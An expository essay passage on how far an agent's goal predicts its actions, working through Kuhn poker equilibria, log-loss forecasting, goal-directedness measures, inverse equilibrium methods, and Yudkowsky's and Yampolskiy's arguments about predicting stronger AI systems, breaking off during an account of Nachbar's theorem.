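The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how goals predict behaviour. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. From what he calls the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions and assume that the machine works properly. From the intentional stance, the opponent would ignore the hardware and the program, suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and work out the most rational move.

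Dennett recommends the intentional stance when a system is probably well designed for its goal and predicting it from its physics or its design is impractical. He thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. Libratus and Pluribus fit his description even better, since their strategies came from self-play and are far too large to read through. Dennett asks only whether treating the computer as a rational agent gives good predictions, not whether it really has desires. A goal-based model makes predictions of this kind.

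One difficulty Dennett also lists is that the method may not single out a move, because the goals and information "do not dictate any one best move". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) repeats that reasoning from beliefs and desires yields a decision in many cases but not all. In Kuhn poker at equilibrium, for example, betting and checking do equally well for a first player who holds J.

When two chess moves are equally good, an observer who knows only the player's goal can't predict how often the player will choose each. In poker, the observer can predict more by taking the intentional stance towards both players at once and looking for an equilibrium. This requires no information beyond what a goal-based model already includes. For the second player in Kuhn poker, the equilibrium fixes both probabilities at 1/3. The first player's frequencies depend on the free number *a*, which is a problem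 for this view, but they are just as exact once *a* is known.

### Scoring a forecast of frequencies

A single bluff can't show whether a forecast of 1/3 was right, so the observer needs a score to average over many hands. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the action taken. With base 2 logarithms, a forecaster who gave the action a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, one who gave it 1/4 loses 2 bits, and one who called it impossible has an infinite loss. Forecasters get the lowest average loss by stating the true frequencies, but some loss remains if the player acts at random.

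When the player holds a hidden card, the average loss has three parts:

expected log loss = uncertainty from the player's random draw + uncertainty from the hidden card + penalty for a wrong forecast

Take the first move in Kuhn poker when *a* is 1/3. The first player bets J a third of the time, never bets Q and always bets K. The three cards are equally likely, so the player bets in 4/9 of all hands and checks in 5/9. An observer who knows this but can't see the card faces an uncertainty of

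−(4/9) log₂(4/9) − (5/9) log₂(5/9) = 0.991 bits.

An observer who can see the card is unsure of the player's move only when the card is J. A choice with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 carries 0.918 bits of uncertainty, and J comes up in a third of the hands, so the player's random choice accounts for 0.306 bits on average. The other 0.685 bits, more than two-thirds of an outsider's uncertainty, come from not seeing the card.

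Seeing the card also lets the observer predict the player's move more often. Without seeing it, the observer does best by always guessing "check", which is right in 5/9 of hands. With the card visible, the observer guesses "bet" for K and "check" for the other two cards. This is wrong only when the player bluffs, which happens in 1/9 of hands, so the observer is right in 8/9 of them.

When an observer can't see the cards, a wrong forecast can be almost as good as the best possible one. Someone who believes that the first player never bluffs would expect a bet only with K, in a third of the hands. That forecast loses 1.029 bits per hand on average, 0.038 more than the best possible. Giving betting and checking equal chances loses exactly 1 bit, 0.009 more than the best possible, so a perfect forecast of this move is hardly better than a coin toss. With the cards visible, the perfect forecast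 loses 0.306 bits on average and the coin toss still loses 1, while the forecast that ruled out bluffing has an infinite loss at the first bluff.

An observer who can't see the cards can still detect wrong frequencies, given a long enough record. In 9,000 hands, the equilibrium player should open with a bet about 4,000 times, with a standard deviation of 47. A player who bluffed with half of all jacks would do so about 4,500 times. The observer could confidently reject the forecast of 4/9, even though no single hand contradicts it.

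### What access to the program adds

An observer with access to the program's code could take the design stance and read the probabilities directly. For Kuhn poker, they fit in a small table. Libratus's blueprint for the early rounds is a much larger table of the same kind, but for later rounds the observer would have to run the program's own search. Reading the probabilities removes the penalty for a wrong forecast but leaves the other two parts of the loss unchanged, so an outsider who had already worked out the right frequencies from the goal would gain nothing by reading them.

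To predict the actual move, the observer also needs to know the program's card and the random number it is about to draw. Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a stored state into the next number and then updates the state. The starting state is called the seed. The numbers look random in statistical tests, but anyone who has the seed and knows how many numbers the program has used can compute the rest.

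Suppose a Kuhn poker program draws a number between 0 and 1 and bets if the number is below the betting probability in its table. If the next number is 0.21, the program bets with J, whose entry is 1/3, and checks with Q, whose entry is 0. The table below gives the results for an observer who already knows the frequencies, for the first move and again with *a* at 1/3.

| What else the observer knows | Remaining uncertainty | Best possible hit rate |
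|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.991 bits | 5/9 |
| The next random number | 0.918 bits | 2/3 |
| The card | 0.306 bits | 8/9 |
| The card and the next random number | 0 | 1 |

The random number is of little use to an observer who doesn't know the card. If the number is below 1/3, the program bets with J or K and checks with Q. If it is above 1/3, the program bets only with K. Either way, the program plays one card differently from the other two, so the observer still has to guess whether it holds that card.

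In a program like Pluribus, the random number generator also affects the probabilities, because sampled CFR deals random cards during the search. Two copies with different seeds could reach slightly different strategies for the same hand. Some generators have no seed to copy. Dennett mentions a radium "randomizer" as an exception to his claim that physics could in principle predict a chess computer's reply, since it would make the machine's behaviour depend on chance events at the atomic scale.

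A player's goal gives no information about its random seed, because any seed is equally good for winning chips as long as the opponents don't know it. So a forecaster who reasons from the goal can at best predict how often the player makes each move, not which move the random draw will select.

### Harsanyi's alternative to dice

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed an explanation of mixed strategies in which nobody randomizes. Each player has private reasons for preferring one action to another, too slight to include in the description of the game, and always takes the action that is best given those reasons. Opponents can't see the reasons, so the player's choices look random to them.

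Kuhn poker provides a case like this. Suppose a first player with a jack has a private taste for or against bluffing, whose value varies from hand to hand and is equally likely to be anywhere between -0.01 and +0.01 chips. If the second player calls with a queen 33.6% of the time, slightly more than the usual third, a bluff loses about 0.0033 chips more than a check on average. The taste for bluffing outweighs this loss a third of the time, so the first player bluffs with one jack in three without randomizing. As the range of tastes shrinks towards zero, the second player's calling rate approaches 1/3. Harsanyi showed that mixed equilibria in nearly all games can arise as limits of this kind.

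Similarly, economists who study markets often treat a firm's production costs or a customer's tastes as random, even though the firm and the customer know them.

If Harsanyi's account were true of a poker player, an observer who learned the player's private tastes could predict every bluff. Libratus and Pluribus have no such tastes and draw their moves at random from probabilities they have computed. But the state of a pseudorandom generator, like a private taste, is a hidden fact that determines the move. A record of play might contain the same frequencies under either account, and a forecast of those frequencies would be equally right.

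### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how well a goal predicts behaviour, which Dennett's account of the intentional stance lacks. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system scores highly for a goal if assuming it pursues that goal predicts its actions much better than a uniform guess does.

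Calculating the score starts with a list of every average result that the system could achieve. Each result is matched with the most random behaviour that achieves it, since anything less random would assume something about the system beyond its goal and its level of skill. The behaviour that best predicts what the system does is then used as the prediction. The score is the average log probability that this prediction gives to the system's actions, minus the same figure for a uniform guess.

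For a single decision, every behaviour on the list has the same form:

P(action) = exp(β × average payoff of the action) / sum of the same expression over all actions

The number β measures how reliably the system picks better actions. When β is zero, the system chooses completely at random. As β grows, the system becomes more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit it never chooses a worse one. Dennett advises starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising downward where the evidence requires it. Lowering β is one way to make that revision numerically.

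The paper's main example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. With payoffs of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best fit is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80%. The mouse scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural units that MacDermott and colleagues use. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

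MacDermott and colleagues also tested optimal players in a small grid world with a cliff, varying the number of squares that counted as the goal. The score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. In their explanation, the score generally falls because when more ways of behaving do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. Poker has many equally good ways to behave, because when a player is indifferent between actions, every mixture of them is equally profitable.

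### A test with the jack

Suppose an observer applies this method to the first move in Kuhn poker and treats the second player's equilibrium strategy as fixed. With J, betting and checking both average −1, so the formula gives each action a probability of 1/2 at every β, but the equilibrium player with *a* at 1/3 bets only a third of the time. The prediction is further off with K, where both actions average +7/6 and the formula again gives 1/2, but this player always bets. The prediction is right only for Q, where checking is strictly better and a very high β predicts a check with near certainty.

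The forecast's log loss is 1 bit when the player holds a jack or king and 0 with a queen, an average of 2/3 of a bit. The equilibrium forecast's average log loss is 0.306 bits when the card is visible. On the goal-directedness scale, the equilibrium player scores 1/3 of a bit out of a possible 1, all of it from checking with a queen. A player who bet every jack and checked every king would get the same score, although an opponent who noticed could win chips from them.

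This result follows from the paper's definitions. In the proof about the form of these behaviours, MacDermott and colleagues state that the most random way to achieve the best result is to choose evenly among the actions of highest value. They also show that a player reaches the maximum score by following the *only* optimal policy, but a player at a mixed equilibrium always has other policies that earn as much. They designed the measure for a single decision-maker whose surroundings don't respond, so its failure here isn't a mistake on their part. They note that such a decision-maker always has an optimal policy without any randomness. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness differently, by how much a policy looks like a near-optimal one for some randomly chosen reward. They too start from settings with one decision-maker, where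 no opponent can exploit a predictable choice.

A model of perfect play against a fixed opponent can predict a bluffing rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 with J, but never 1/3, whichever opponent it assumes. The best policy with J is never to bluff against a second player who calls too often, and always to bluff against one who folds too often. An observer could get 1/3 by assuming that the second player calls slightly too often and the first player makes some errors, but this would treat a carefully chosen frequency as a mistake.

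The observer can correct the forecast by giving the second player a goal as well. Suppose the first player bet half of all jacks and half of all kings. That is one bluff for every strong bet, far above the equilibrium ratio of one to three, so a competent second player would call with every queen, not with one in three as the observer assumed. At the equilibrium ratio, a player who always bets kings must bet a third of all jacks. The goal of winning chips leads to the right frequency only if the observer applies it to both players.

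### The inverse equilibrium method

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) address what they call the inverse equilibrium problem, which is to infer players' preferences from observed play. Their forecasting method takes all the players' incentives into account. It assumes only that the payoffs are a weighted sum of things the observer can measure, such as travel time and fuel in a game between drivers, so the observer doesn't need to know the exact payoffs.

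Like CFR, the method uses regret, but to describe players' behaviour rather than improve it. The observer calculates how much each player would have gained in the observed play from each simple change of plan, such as taking the back road whenever they would have taken the highway. The forecast must then satisfy strong rationality, which means that whatever weights the players put on time and fuel, their greatest regret under the forecast must be no larger than in the observed play. Many forecasts meet this condition, and the method picks the most random one, which Waugh and colleagues show has the lowest worst-case log loss among them.

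A longer version, *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018), shows that if the observed players are within ε of a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as two-player poker, then the forecast strategies are within 2ε of one. The result assumes that the observer knows the true frequencies of play and measures regret against fixed alternative strategies. In Kuhn poker with exact equilibrium play, ε is zero, so the forecast must also be an equilibrium, with three bets with K for every bluff with J. The single-player forecast was 1/2 for each. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecast has the same value of *a* as the observed player.

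Because the method learns from observed play, it is only partly goal-based. In poker, though, the payoffs are known, and perfect play would mean zero regret. An observer who assumes these payoffs and perfect play could look for the most random zero-regret strategies without watching any hands. Waugh and colleagues mention earlier work that combined equilibrium and maximum entropy in this way for games with known payoffs.

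### How well the method forecasts

The first experiment used a simulated game in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and a little about fuel, and followed a jointly stable plan that also kept their combined travel time and fuel use low. Waugh and colleagues compared their method with three others: counting how often each combination occurred, a logistic regression on the outcomes' payoffs, and a method that treated each driver as a lone decision-maker. Their method was close to its best after only 16 observations. Counting eventually overtook it, but needed about 10,000 observations to do so.

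They then changed the game and forecast the drivers' behaviour without any observations of the new version. The old frequencies don't apply here, so counting is no use, and they compared their method only with the regression. The table gives the log loss of each forecast.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
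| A gas shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

A uniform guess would have a loss of about 6.8 in these games, and the true frequencies about 2.7. The inverse equilibrium method closed roughly 81% to 94% of this gap, and the regression 64% to 84%. This is good evidence that goals predict frequencies, because the drivers' preferences still helped predict their choices after the rules changed. But the drivers were simulated and followed a stable plan, so the experiment couldn't test whether real players do.

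Waugh and colleagues also used records of a laboratory game in which four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. The experimenters set the payoffs so that the equilibrium rate of entry was 50% on average. A forecast of 50% for each student has a log loss of 4 bits per round, and a forecast from counts of past combinations of choices did only slightly better. Using only the game's expected payoffs, the inverse equilibrium method did substantially better than both and also beat the regression. The students' choices therefore had a pattern that a plain equilibrium forecast would not capture. When the researchers added information about earlier rounds, the regression came much closer to the inverse equilibrium method and beat it when there was little data.

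Their last experiment covered six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over fifteen years. In each quarter, each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, and in more than 80% of cases no chain did anything. Compared with predicting from counts of past outcomes, the inverse equilibrium method reduced log loss by 6.3%, the single-player method by 4.3% and the regression by 2.6%. All three predicted equally well whether any chain would act, and the advantage of modelling the competition came entirely from predicting which chain it would be. The gain is modest, but it is where this view implies it should be, since a chain's decision to build depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

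These games are far from poker, where players hide cards and want to be unpredictable. *What game are we playing?* (2018), by Ling, Fang and Kolter, comes closer with a one-card poker game that extends Kuhn's to larger decks. The program uses the players' actions to estimate how likely each card is to be dealt, adjusting its estimate until the equilibrium for that deck matches the play. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) notes that this worked only on tiny settings with four cards, and uses a faster method to estimate how rational the players are, fitting the estimate by log loss. The players in the second experiment were simulated too, with actions drawn from the equilibria that the method assumes. Its results therefore support the link between incentives and frequencies in the mathematics of poker, but don't show how closely a real player's frequencies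 follow it.

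## The case that outcomes can be forecast where moves cannot

To forecast how often a poker player will make each move, an observer has to repeat the player's own calculation. This takes only a page of algebra for Kuhn poker, but Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days to compute. It is easier to use the player's goal to forecast only the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued for this in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with chess as his example.

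### Predicting the win without the moves

If a chess player could predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move in any position, the player could make those same moves and play at least as well. So a weaker player can't predict a stronger opponent's every move. Yudkowsky adds that exact prediction would take more than equal skill, because the predictor would also have to foresee the opponent's mistakes.

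Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, generalizes this in *Vinge's Principle*. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he couldn't write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it a stronger player than themselves. They still knew that it would try to win, and the better it became, the more confidently they could expect it to succeed. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure of a more capable agent's moves while being confident of their result.

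The rule is about what people can foresee from their own understanding of the game, and Arbital limits it to predictions made without a machine's help. A reader of Arbital objects that anyone could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That's true in principle, but it would take far too long.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a companion essay, Yudkowsky asks what it means to call Kasparov a great player if you can't predict his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the final position, which he expects to be a win for Kasparov.

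He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Before he gets into the car, he can predict that they will reach the airport, wherever the trip starts, even though he can't predict any of the turns. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

### RandomBlue

A forecaster who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still give each legal move a probability. These probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Yudkowsky points out that calibration alone is easy. With 37 legal moves, a forecaster can give each a probability of 1/37 and be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will be played. A useful forecast must also give likely moves higher probabilities than unlikely ones.

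Yudkowsky then imagines a program that draws its moves at random from his own forecast of Kasparov. In Arbital's version, the forecast is of Deep Blue and the program is called RandomBlue. On every turn, the forecaster has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue is weaker than the forecaster because it only sometimes plays the move the forecaster thinks is best, which the forecaster would always play.

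Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so if it makes a move the forecaster thought unlikely, that move is probably better than it looked, and the forecaster should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and the forecaster should expect an easier win.

Suppose on each turn one move looks like a blunder, and the forecaster gives it a 5% chance. If the forecast is calibrated, Deep Blue will make about two such moves in a game of 40 turns, and so will RandomBlue. But Deep Blue makes them in the positions where they work, while RandomBlue makes them at random, and they are usually real blunders. The forecast gets the rates right but misses which features of the position make a move good. Arbital attributes this to the forecaster's limited ability to reason. Everything that decides whether a move is good is visible on the board,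 but the forecaster can't work out all the consequences.

An article from the Future of Life Institute makes the same inference about AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals at the board game Go. The professionals thought it was making mistakes, partly because they expected a strong player to build visible territory early. Someone who thinks X is the best move and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that X was worse than they thought, or that Y was better.

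### The same experiment in poker

A poker program that had Pluribus's exact probabilities for every hand in every situation and drew its own random numbers would play exactly as well as Pluribus, because Pluribus also chooses its actions by drawing from those probabilities. Yet the two programs would often act differently with the same cards. A perfect forecast of the probabilities therefore captures all of Pluribus's skill but doesn't specify its next move. By contrast, if Deep Blue always makes the same move in a given position, a perfect forecast of its play must include that move.

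The copy succeeds where RandomBlue fails because the individual draws in a mixed strategy have no hidden connection to winning that the copy could lose. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a bluff with a jack is worth the same every time, so it doesn't matter which jacks the draw selects. Arbital's explanation of surprising moves excludes exact ties, which it describes as unlikely in a program that searches deeply and calculates the value of each move to many decimal places. In poker, ties are a condition of equilibrium, because a player must be indifferent between the moves being mixed. So when someone expects X and sees Y, another possible explanation is that the two moves were equally good and the draw selected Y.

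A rare action within the support need not be a sign of hidden skill. In Kuhn poker with *a* at 0.03, the first player bluffs with only 3% of jacks. Betting the jack is rare, but it averages −1, the same as checking, so an observer who can see the jack has no reason to expect a better result after the bet than before it.

An observer who can't see the card does learn something from the bet, since the player bets kings three times as often as jacks. The player's expected result for the hand rises from −1/18 to

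(3/4 × 7/6) − (1/4 × 1) = +5/8.

The forecast improves because the player probably has a king. It would improve just as much even if the observer had already known the player's strategy perfectly.

The copy has to use a separate set of probabilities for each hand. In Kuhn poker with *a* at 1/3, the best forecast without seeing the cards is that the player will open with a bet in 4/9 of hands. A program that opened with a bet 4/9 of the time whatever its card would match that forecast, but it would be a poker version of RandomBlue. It would bet queens, which the equilibrium player never bets, and it would bluff too often for the number of kings it bets. If it followed the equilibrium for the rest of the hand, its average loss against an equilibrium opponent would rise from 0.056 to 0.080 chips per hand. An opponent who knew its strategy could win about 0.21 chips per hand.

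Some surprises in poker are like those in chess. Most professionals considered Pluribus's donk bets a mistake, so a forecast based on their ideas of good play would have given those bets little or no chance. A random draw can't explain why a strong program regularly made them. More likely, donk betting is better than the professionals thought, though Pluribus's play is only approximately optimal and some of these bets may have been errors.

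### What more intelligence would remove

An observer may fail to predict a move because they can't work out what good play requires. Vinge's principle describes this kind of uncertainty, which more intelligence or computing time would reduce. An observer may also fail because the player's card is hidden or the player is about to make a random draw. Thinking harder can improve the observer's estimate of the player's range, but it can't reveal the card or the draw. More intelligence can reduce only one of the three parts of log loss, the penalty for a wrong forecast.

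Kuhn poker shows the second kind of uncertainty on its own. Arbital notes that Vingean unpredictability may not hold in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the optimal play and nobody can improve on it. Kuhn poker is such a domain, since anyone who has read the table of equilibrium strategies knows as much about the game as a superintelligence could. But when *a* is 1/3, the choice between betting and checking a jack still carries 0.918 bits of uncertainty, for a beginner and a superintelligence alike.

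Unpredictable moves are a reason to expect a player to win only if they are unpredictable because the player is more skilled. A program that picks rock, paper or scissors at random takes a few lines of code. No opponent can predict its moves, however intelligent, but it only breaks even on average against any opponent.

Hold'em combines both kinds of uncertainty. A person playing Pluribus doesn't know how often it makes each move, which a better analyst could estimate, and also doesn't know its cards or the result of its next random draw. The person can't tell from a few unexpected bets which kind of uncertainty was responsible.

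### How many hands the forecast needs

A player's goal of winning isn't enough to predict that it will win, because its opponents have the same goal. Six copies of Pluribus playing each other would break even on average. Predicting a winner also requires a difference in skill, which is why Yudkowsky's example has Kasparov facing a weaker grandmaster.

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least to break even on average. Pluribus has no such guarantee with six players, so confidence that it will win has to come from its past results.

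A single hand says almost nothing about who is better. In the format with five professionals, Pluribus's result of 48 mbb/game had a standard error of 25 over 10,000 hands. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of one hand divided by the square root of the number of hands, so one hand had a standard deviation of

25 × √10,000 = 2,500 mbb,

or 2.5 big blinds. That is after AIVAT's ninefold cut in variance, so the standard deviation in actual chips was about three times as large, or 7.5 big blinds. With a big blind of $100, the average win was $4.80 per hand, which the technology news site TechSpot rounded to $5, and the standard deviation was about $750.

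A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. For a result of 48 to exclude zero, the number of hands *n* has to satisfy

1.96 × 2,500 / √*n* < 48,

which gives *n* > (4,900 / 48)², or roughly 10,400 hands. Pluribus played slightly fewer, which is why its interval just includes zero. Without AIVAT the requirement is nine times as large, about 94,000 hands.

Even these numbers are optimistic. A player whose true edge is 48 will score below 48 in about half of all samples, so 10,400 hands give only an even chance of a clear result. An 80% chance requires about 21,300 hands. Halving the edge quadruples the number of hands needed.

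The table below shows how likely a player with a true edge of 48 mbb/game is to be ahead in actual chips. It assumes hands are independent and total winnings follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for the shorter sessions.

| Hands played | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Yudkowsky could be nearly certain of losing a single game to Kasparov, but an observer who knows Pluribus's exact edge can be that sure of a profit only over tens of thousands of hands. The forecast becomes reliable over that many hands because the luck averages out, leaving the effect of skill.

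In Kuhn poker, a forecast of how often a player bets can be easier to check than a forecast of the outcome, although no one can predict the individual bets. With *a* at 1/3, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand and opens with a bet in 4/9 of hands, which is 1/18 less than half. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 1.35 chips, so an observer needs about 2,300 hands to show that the first player is losing. Opening bets vary much less from hand to hand, so about 300 hands are enough to show that the player opens with a bet less than half the time.

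### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI safety, goes further than Yudkowsky and claims to prove the point. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even knowing its final goals. By his argument, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

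The proof can at most rule out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions across every domain, including those where people don't know the best play. A person can predict its move in noughts and crosses whenever only one move avoids defeat, and doing so doesn't make them as smart as the superintelligence in general. The proof also assumes that the predictions come from the person's own reasoning. Someone with a copy of a poker program, its cards and its random seed could predict every action without understanding poker.

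Poker supports Yampolskiy's conclusion that knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict each action, but for a different reason. His proof depends on the system being smarter than the person predicting it, whereas in Kuhn poker even an equally good player, who could play the same strategy perfectly, can't predict an equilibrium player's bluffs. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a simple heuristic, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Kuhn poker is an exception, since two perfect players are equally intelligent and still surprise each other.

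A poker player can be unpredictable within known limits. An observer of an equilibrium player in Kuhn poker can't predict whether the player will bluff with the next jack, but can be certain that the player will never fold a king. Poker therefore gives little support to Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible.

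## The case that the goal leaves the frequencies open

An observer can predict from a player's goal how often it will bet only if that goal leads to a single set of frequencies. In Kuhn poker, the goal of winning chips leads to infinitely many sets, and at a six-player table nobody can show that good play leads to an equilibrium. A sceptic can therefore accept the theory of mixed strategies and still doubt that knowing a player's goal helps much in predicting its frequencies.

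### One goal, many frequencies

At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the first player can open with a bet in anywhere from 0 to 4/9 of hands and do equally well. An observer who knows only the player's goal therefore can't rule out any rate in that range.

Under log loss, the most cautious forecast is an opening bet in 17.6% of hands, which keeps the penalty below 0.28 bits per hand whatever the value of *a*. That penalty can still be up to seven times as large as the penalty for assuming that a player with *a* at 1/3 never bluffs.

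Someone who thinks that goals predict frequencies has a good reply. Every equilibrium in the family has the same value, and whenever the first player bets, there is one bluff for every three kings. The first player must choose six probabilities, one for each information set, and in equilibrium *a* determines all of them. If a player opens with a bet in 2/9 of hands, *a* must be 1/6. The observer can then forecast that this player will call with half of all queens after checking, even without having seen a queen. The goal leaves only one number open, and the observer can get it from the record of play. For hold'em, though, nobody has worked out the full family of equilibria, so an observer can't tell how many such numbers remain open.

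A player who wants to win chips doesn't have to play an equilibrium strategy. Against a second player who folds every queen, a first player does better by bluffing with every jack. Brown and Sandholm note that the programs that had beaten top humans at two-player games all aimed for equilibrium instead of looking for their opponents' weaknesses. They add that methods for exploiting opponents still needed too many hands to compete with humans outside small games. An observer who expects such a program to play an equilibrium strategy is therefore relying on its designers' choice as well as its goal.

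### When equilibrium strategies don't fit together

The reply about Kuhn poker depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum. In other games, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. In the Lemonade Stand Game, for example, players try to spread out around a ring. If three players stand at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, each is four hours from the nearest rival, and moving would only bring a player closer to one of them. Standing at 1, 5 and 9 works just as well, as does any other rotation.

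If the sellers choose their places independently and at random, the average distance to the nearest rival falls from four hours to two. If they have found a way to coordinate, an observer who knows what they want can predict that they will be evenly spaced, but not where any one of them will stand. If they haven't coordinated, the prediction of even spacing is wrong too.

Battle of the Sexes, a standard example in game theory, has the same problem with only two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses it to explain why equilibrium is a poor guide outside two-player zero-sum games. A wife and husband each choose between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2, and if both go to the football, the payoffs are swapped. If they go to different places, both get nothing.

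The game has three equilibria. Both can choose the opera, both can choose the football, or each can choose their own favourite with probability 3/5. Even an observer who knows both goals exactly therefore can't tell whether the wife will go to the opera always, never or three times in five. Her average result is 3, 2 or 1.2 respectively, so the goals don't determine the outcome either. If she follows the opera equilibrium while he follows the football one, both get their worst result. Adding a third player who loses whatever the couple gain makes the game zero-sum and leaves the couple's equilibria unchanged, so the goals can also leave the frequencies and results open in three-player zero-sum games.

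The same problem arises in three-player Kuhn poker, which adds an ace to the deck. Once someone bets, each of the other two players calls or folds. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) derived an infinite family of equilibria in which one player can shift winnings between the other two.

Ganzfried and colleagues built programs from two members of the family. In both, the first player always checks at the start. In one, the second player then always checks too. In the other, the second player always bets an ace, never bets a king, and bluffs with a quarter of all jacks and queens, so it bets in 3/8 of hands. The second player can therefore meet the same goal whether it always bets the best card or never does.

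Ganzfried and colleagues tested both equilibrium versions against ten programs that students had written for a class project. Every group of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards dealt in each order. Each equilibrium version finished about 281,000 chips ahead in total, and the best student program about 254,000. The result supports the view that outcomes are easier to forecast than moves, since two very different ways of betting won almost the same amount. But the opponents were class projects, and the researchers warn that the result may not extend to other games.

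### Pluribus and donk betting

Brown and Sandholm aimed to make Pluribus consistently beat people, including the best professionals. They did not aim for any particular solution from game theory, because of the problems with equilibrium in larger groups, and they do not claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium.

In games with more than two players, CFR still learns to avoid strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. An observer could safely forecast that a well-trained program will avoid these. But as Ganzfried and colleagues note, only a very small fraction of the actions in full hold'em are dominated, so this forecast rules out very little. They also report that CFR came close to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but not in three-player Leduc hold'em, another simplified form of poker. An outsider can't narrow the forecast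 by computing an equilibrium independently, because nobody knows an efficient way to do this for games with more than two players.

For example, Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by calling to end one betting round and then betting first in the next. The usual argument against this is that the opponent who made the last bet probably has the stronger range and will often bet again, so the caller can check and wait.

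The professionals and Pluribus had the same goal of winning chips, played by the same rules and played extremely well. A goal-based model should therefore give the same forecast for both, but their rates of donk betting differed widely. At a six-player table, the value of a donk bet depends on what the other five players do, so several rates could each be right against different opponents, and neither side was necessarily making a mistake. Pluribus did follow the professionals' custom on limping, but nobody could have worked out from the goal alone that it would keep that custom and depart from the one on donk betting.

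### Nachbar's theorem

Two results from economics show that even perfectly rational players can watch each other for a long time without learning each other's frequencies and settling into an equilibrium. An observer therefore can't assume that experience will lead players to an equilibrium that could be forecast.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers two players who know each other's payoffs and repeat a game forever, giving less weight to later rounds. Each starts with a belief about the opponent's plan for the whole series, chooses the best plan given that belief, and updates the belief by the rules of probability. A player "learns to predict" if their forecasts for the coming rounds get as close as we like to the true probabilities. If the opponent chooses moves by tossing a coin, the player only has to predict that, not how the coin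 will land.

No forecasting method can give accurate probabilities against every opponent. An opponent choosing between left and right can always play left when the method gives left a probability of 1/2 or less, and always play right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round.

Nachbar therefore asks only that players learn to predict a limited set of plans, which he calls conventional. These could be all the plans below some level of complexity. To avoid assuming an equilibrium from the start, he requires the set to be neutral, which involves five conditions:

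- The set doesn't depend on the payoffs.
- It treats both players alike and doesn't depend on the names of the actions.
- If it contains a plan, it also contains trivial variations, such as the same plan with heads and tails swapped.
- Giving a player more actions doesn't remove plans from the set.
- For every plan that randomises, it contains a pure plan that uses only actions the random one might take.

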